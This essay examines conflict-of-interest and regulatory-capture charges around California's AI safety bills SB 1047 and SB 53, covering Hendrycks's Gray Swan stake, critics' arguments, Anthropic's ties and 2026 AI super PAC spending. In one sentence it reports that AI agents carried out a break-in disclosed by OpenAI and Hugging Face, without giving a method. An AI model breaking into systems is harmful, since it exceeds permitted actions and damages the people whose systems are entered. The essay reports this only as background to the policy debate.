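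The amount of new business this would have created depends on how much the bill would have changed what companies were already doing, and its supporters' testimony supported different answers. At the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 July, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), Wiener stressed that the big developers had already committed to this kind of testing. If they kept that commitment without the bill, it would have added little demand. But Hendrycks, testifying for the bill, said that voluntary commitments weren't a reliable way to ensure safety and that SB 1047 would create "powerful incentives" to prioritise it. If he was right, companies would have done more testing because of the bill, and some of the extra spending could have gone to Gray Swan.

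The British government had already given Gray Swan a contract worth about £129,000 for work on safeguards and on measuring how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. Gorrell suggested that the contract put the company in a good position to sponsor similar legislation in Britain. This is speculation, and the contract is better evidence that Gray Swan could sell its services where no such law existed.

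Hendrycks's opening statement at the hearing supports a stronger complaint than any in the article. He introduced himself as an AI researcher and the director of CAIS, named the Action Fund as a co-sponsor and listed some of his research, but he didn't mention Gray Swan, which launched two weeks later. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who testified against the bill, named four companies he had co-founded and said that three were commercialising AI. Stoica was probably giving his credentials rather than disclosing an interest, but legislators therefore knew about his companies when they weighed his testimony. They could not have learned about Gray Swan from Hendrycks's statement. Pirate Wires mentioned his testimony but not the omission.

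Hendrycks had a conflict of interest in July 2024, because he owned part of a company that the bill might have helped and was urging legislators to pass the bill. This is true even if Wiener made every decision about the text and Gray Swan never audited anyone. The conflict doesn't show that money influenced him, and the article offers no evidence that it did. The article also doesn't say when Hendrycks co-founded Gray Swan, which would help establish whether he was thinking about the company when the sponsors began work on the bill.

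### The divestment

Six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) responded that it had no position on SB 1047, was not and would not become a compliance auditing company, and had a business model independent of the bill. It wanted to sell to AI developers of every size, whereas the bill covered only the largest models. Gray Swan answered the claim about auditing more firmly than Hendrycks had. Its response is less convincing about testing tools, because a law can increase sales of a product that was not designed with that law in mind.

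The company also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. He told TIME that he takes $1 a year and no equity from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, to avoid conflicts of interest. When he became an adviser to the data company Scale AI in November 2024, he told Goldman that the job paid $12 a year, without equity.

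Alexander defended Hendrycks on Astral Codex Ten, writing that he had a reputation for being incorruptible, having given away about $20 million in AI company equity after "trolls" tried to use it to discredit his lobbying. After readers questioned this, Alexander added a footnote saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth nowhere near that much and that the $20 million was xAI equity Hendrycks says he turned down. Alexander doesn't put a value on the Gray Swan shares. Turning down the xAI equity is good evidence that Hendrycks cares about more than money, but it doesn't show how much he gave up over SB 1047.

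After divesting, Hendrycks had no shares in Gray Swan that could gain value if the bill became law. Someone who had promoted the bill to make money would probably not have given up his shares a month before the final votes. The history of the audit requirement also suggests that profit was not his motive. The final text in LegiPlex moved the audits from 2028 to 2026, which would have created demand two years sooner, but legislators made that change in August, after the announcement.

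Divesting didn't change the fact that Hendrycks had a stake in Gray Swan when he testified on 2 July, and he announced the divestment only after critics had made an issue of the stake. Gray Swan didn't disclose whether he would sell the shares, give them away or return them to the company, and selling them at a good price would have been a smaller sacrifice than giving them away. He also kept an unpaid role at the company, which he had helped to found, and he might still have felt loyal to it. But loyalty is a much weaker concern than a financial stake, and it would apply to almost any expert who advises both companies and legislators.

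The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, according to FastDemocracy (2024), and the Senate approved the final text the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Its successor, SB 53, had already lost its own audit requirement when Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* assessed its prospects in 2025.

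## The charge of regulatory capture by a coordinated lobby

Hendrycks's shares gave him a financial interest in one bill. Critics who allege regulatory capture make the much broader claim that a network of donors, charities and officials has made AI regulation in general serve its own ends.

The economist George Stigler set out the theory of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". It can use the state to win subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. It tends to succeed because a few companies share the gains while many people share the costs. If a rule costs 100 million customers a dollar each and gives ten companies $10 million each, the companies will lobby hard for it and hardly any customer will bother to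 object. Stigler found that American states in the 1930s tended to set lower weight limits for lorries where lorries most threatened the railways.

A movement can also get its beliefs adopted as policy without making anyone richer. Stigler's theory fits this case badly because the mechanism he described depends on profit. Whether this counts as capture is debatable, since environmentalists and temperance campaigners did much the same thing, and their supporters would call it winning an argument. "Capture" is a better description when officials hear only one side, or when the campaigners end up enforcing the rules they wrote.

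The two forms can work together. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they disapproved of drink and the bootleggers because the ban closed their legal competitors for a day.

### Who alleges which form

Pirate Wires mostly alleges the movement form of capture. In summer 2024 it published *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an essay by Dean W. Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. Ball wrote that after ChatGPT appeared, legislators turned to groups funded by effective altruists "if only because they were the only ones who showed up". He summarized those groups' advice as "put us in charge of AI development and AI chips", and borrowed an OpenAI employee's description of their community as "structurally power-seeking". He added that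 people who help write a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it, and he mentioned Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan. But he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and he listed "Big Tech" among the bill's opponents, which would be odd if the bill favored the industry.

In October 2025, David Sacks accused the AI company Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". Academics on the other side of politics use the term for nearly the opposite complaint. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue that the large AI companies have so much influence over regulation that they threaten the rule of law.

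Sacks later blurred the distinction. He accepted that Anthropic's motive might be ideological, but said, "Regardless, I do think it is a form of regulatory capture", because the rules create "moats" that keep newcomers out. MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026) quotes him approvingly. His argument defines capture by its effects alone. By that definition, a hygiene rule that is harder for a street stall to meet than for a supermarket would also count as capture.

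Combining these critics' claims gives a stronger case than any of them makes alone:

- **Premise 1:** The donors who fund AI safety want the same laws as the groups they fund, and they all act together to get them.
- **Premise 2:** Some of those donors have a stake in Anthropic.
- **Premise 3:** The laws they want would cost small AI companies more than large ones.
- **Premise 4:** The officials who make the laws rely on advisers whom the same donors pay.
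- **Conclusion:** So the laws serve the donors and Anthropic instead of the public.

### Coordination or agreement

Groups that share a funder may take the same position because they agree or because they work together. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose funding total Sacks has cited, calls the whole field "top down". But Roytburg (2025) noted in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that her map includes hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs that use similar language without necessarily coordinating. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister".

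Wang (2026) made a more detailed case for coordination in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. Wang described what happened after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the AI agents' break-in on 21 July 2026. Two days later, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and an amended version of another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. Wang linked Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through past jobs, political donations and, in one case, an account on the movement's online forum.

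The nonprofits did coordinate by organising an open letter, and they did it publicly. The bill that appeared two days after the break-in was probably already in draft, but legislators and campaigners of every kind keep proposals ready for a crisis, and the break-in explains the timing. Wang calls the effort "premeditated", but old jobs and forum accounts show only that people in a small field know one another. Nathan Calvin's move from the CAIS Action Fund to Encode, another of SB 1047's sponsors, shows the same thing.

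During its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. Calvin replied that Musk "doesn't fund us" and had nothing to do with SB 53, the bill that followed SB 1047, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He called the subpoena an attempt at intimidation. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, he said, it effectively wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and partner organisation his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas by pointing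 to Encode's support for Musk in the lawsuit.

The denials are specific enough that a bank record could disprove them, which makes them stronger evidence than a general claim of independence. But they concern only Musk. Encode does take money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is close to effective altruism, and discloses this on its website.

### The Anthropic connection

Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. Most funders don't have ties this close to a company whose regulation they care about. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 0.1% stake in Anthropic would be worth $1.5 billion.

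How strongly Moskovitz's investment supports a charge of capture depends on who gets the proceeds. If he keeps them, he has the kind of private interest that Stigler had in mind. If they go to charity, he gains nothing personally from a law that helps Anthropic, but his foundation would have more to give away. The AI safety groups it funds could then expect larger grants, which would give them a reason to criticize Anthropic less. Some of the company's harshest critics come from within effective altruism, so the incentive doesn't silence everyone.

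In either case, a stake in Anthropic only supports the capture charge if the laws in question would help Anthropic.

### Who would bear the cost

SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have exempted most small developers, though the final text also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a covered model. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the range of developers covered as one of the points opponents had misdescribed. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A newcomer therefore has lighter duties than Anthropic until it grows large, so the law favors new competitors over incumbents.

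Ball made the subtler objection that SB 1047 could have hurt small companies even though it never mentioned them. The bill would have made developers liable for some serious crimes that other people committed with their models. A company like Meta might then have stopped publishing its largest models for anyone to download, and startups that built products on those models would have had to buy access to private ones from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

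But the companies' own behaviour doesn't fit the theory very well:

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Tried to "gut" it, according to Calvin; Kwon denied his allegations |
| Google | Opposed it | |
| Meta | Opposed it | |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it | |

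OpenAI and Google sell access to private models, so they should have welcomed a law that drove free competitors out of the market. Musk's xAI was one of the newest AI companies, so a law that protected established companies should have hurt it. SB 53 also had support outside the large AI companies. A California Senate press release quoted the head of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, and the founder of Scorecard, which runs a platform for people building AI agents.

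Anthropic's support for SB 53 could be sincere, self-interested or both, because a company that already publishes its safety plans loses little when the law makes its competitors publish theirs. Still, writing and publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so the requirement is hardly a barrier to entry.

Other proposals would have been much harder on small companies. According to Ball, CAIS once suggested strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. A licensing system, which some people in the same network have favoured, would let the government decide who may compete. The premise about small companies is mostly wrong about the laws California considered but quite plausible for some of these other proposals.

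### Whose advice officials hear

Open Philanthropy paid for Horizon's fellows, and some of its staff believe such quiet work matters. Luke Muehlhauser, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples included government AI safety institutes and export controls on chips. He didn't attribute all of this progress to his own grantees, but his account is better evidence for the movement form of capture than most of what critics have found.

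Ball also pointed to an older connection between Open Philanthropy and Scott Wiener. Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 to the nonprofit California YIMBY by the time the group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. None of the money went to Wiener, but the grant shows that he and the funder agreed about housing, which may have made him more willing to listen to its grantees about AI.

Officials also heard a great deal from the other side. Ball himself described Senate forums at which more than 150 people spoke, including critics of AI regulation, and he credited them with calming Washington down. Cheng and Tanglis reported in 2024 that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI issues in the United States in 2023. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats opposed it.

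Ball, who had worked in the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to President Biden, wrote a New York Times article urging Congress to require independent audits of AI developers. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* called their proposal regulatory capture as well. A simpler explanation seems to be that Ball changed his mind about audits as the models became more capable. If a critic of the network like Ball can come to support one of its main policies, supporting that policy is weak evidence of belonging to the network.

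Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would also require that the laws leave the public worse off. Seat-belt laws save lives even though seat-belt manufacturers profit from them. Whether AI laws would leave the public worse off depends on how dangerous the models are and whether the rules would help, and a list of donors can't establish either.

### The charge in government

In November 2025 Sacks named the supposed network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he blamed the gap on "propaganda money". The polling can't show that the money caused the gap, because the two countries also differ in their media, politics and experience of technology, and Sacks offered nothing to separate the donors' effect from those differences. Adelstein told Roytburg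 that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already rejected Sacks's accusations that October. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei aligned himself with Vice-President JD Vance's call for AI that benefits people. Vance was an awkward ally because he had suggested in February that AI companies asking for regulation might just want to crush future competitors.

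Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his post as AI adviser. On a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Sacks called this "hubristic" and again described Amodei's strategy as regulatory capture, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Baker's story was second-hand, and even if it's accurate, expecting to outcompete other companies is different from using the law to keep them out.

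The attacks widened in September. Nolan and Forlini quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth condemning effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, calling its ideology "dangerous". Part of this hostility probably came from a contract dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and the administration had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

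There's no good evidence that the charge started with Pirate Wires. Its articles on SB 1047 used similar language more than a year before Sacks's post, but Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt, and Politico had been tracing the funding since 2023.

Meanwhile, officials were becoming more worried themselves. In the first half of 2026, the administration discussed reviewing powerful new models before their release, an idea it had dropped when Trump took office. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributed the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding ways to break into software. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. In October, a new body called the Super Intelligence Force ordered a report on AI risks and told Michael to set up a way to report incidents.

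The government's change of course is fairly strong evidence against Sacks's claim that donors manufactured the fear. Even if Anthropic, which built Mythos, profited from the model's fearsome reputation, the government didn't have to rely on the company's word, because the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The administration's attacks haven't persuaded the public. In a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

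### Money in the 2026 elections

Opponents of regulation in the industry had their own super PAC, Leading the Future. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give to candidates. Leading the Future launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) also lists Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity among its backers.

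Public First Action, which opposed Leading the Future, had $20 million from Anthropic and three super PACs of its own. Its starting budget was much smaller than Leading the Future's, but the gap in spending was narrower. Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). A tally by the newsletter Citation Needed, made before the general election, put the Public First network's spending at $23.3 million.

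Sledge (2026) analysed campaign records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

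By October Leading the Future was in trouble. It had reported no new donations for the quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff objected. It had even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Public First, meanwhile, gave another $3 million to a group backing Wiener for Congress. Critics who allege regulatory capture could cite that gift as evidence, because Anthropic is Public First Action's biggest known donor and had endorsed Wiener's SB 53. Anthropic gave its $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. That condition weakens the charge, but the donation could still free up other money for those elections.

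Public First Action also hides some of its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that the group had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from donors it wouldn't name. The criticism is harder to dismiss because Transformer generally favours AI regulation. Transformer also said that Leading the Future named all its donors, but Sledge later found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

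After the vote, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans whom the AI super PACs supported had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. The results are weaker evidence about AI policy than Public First suggested, because only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. But they do make it hard to argue that one coordinated lobby operated without opposition.

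### The critics' own interests

Pirate Wires deserves the same scrutiny as the donors because Solana works at Founders Fund. A hostile writer could connect the outlet to Leading the Future through Peter Thiel, who leads the firm and co-founded Palantir with Lonsdale. That connection would be weak evidence, about as weak as an old account on the Effective Altruism Forum.

A speaker's claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has an interest in the outcome. Suppose someone with money at stake would call a bill harmful nine times out of ten if it were harmful, and eight times out of ten if it weren't. Their complaint should then multiply the odds that the bill is harmful by only 9/8, or about 1.1. If a speaker with nothing to gain would complain nine times out of ten about a harmful bill but only twice out of ten about a harmless one, the factor is 4.5. Both complaints are some evidence of harm,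 so pointing out a speaker's interest can't refute the claim.

The discount applies only to claims that readers have to take on the speaker's word. Anyone could confirm on Gray Swan's website that Hendrycks co-founded it, whatever they thought of Solana or his employer. Ball's judgment that effective altruists are "structurally power-seeking" is much harder to check, so readers have more reason to ask who published it.
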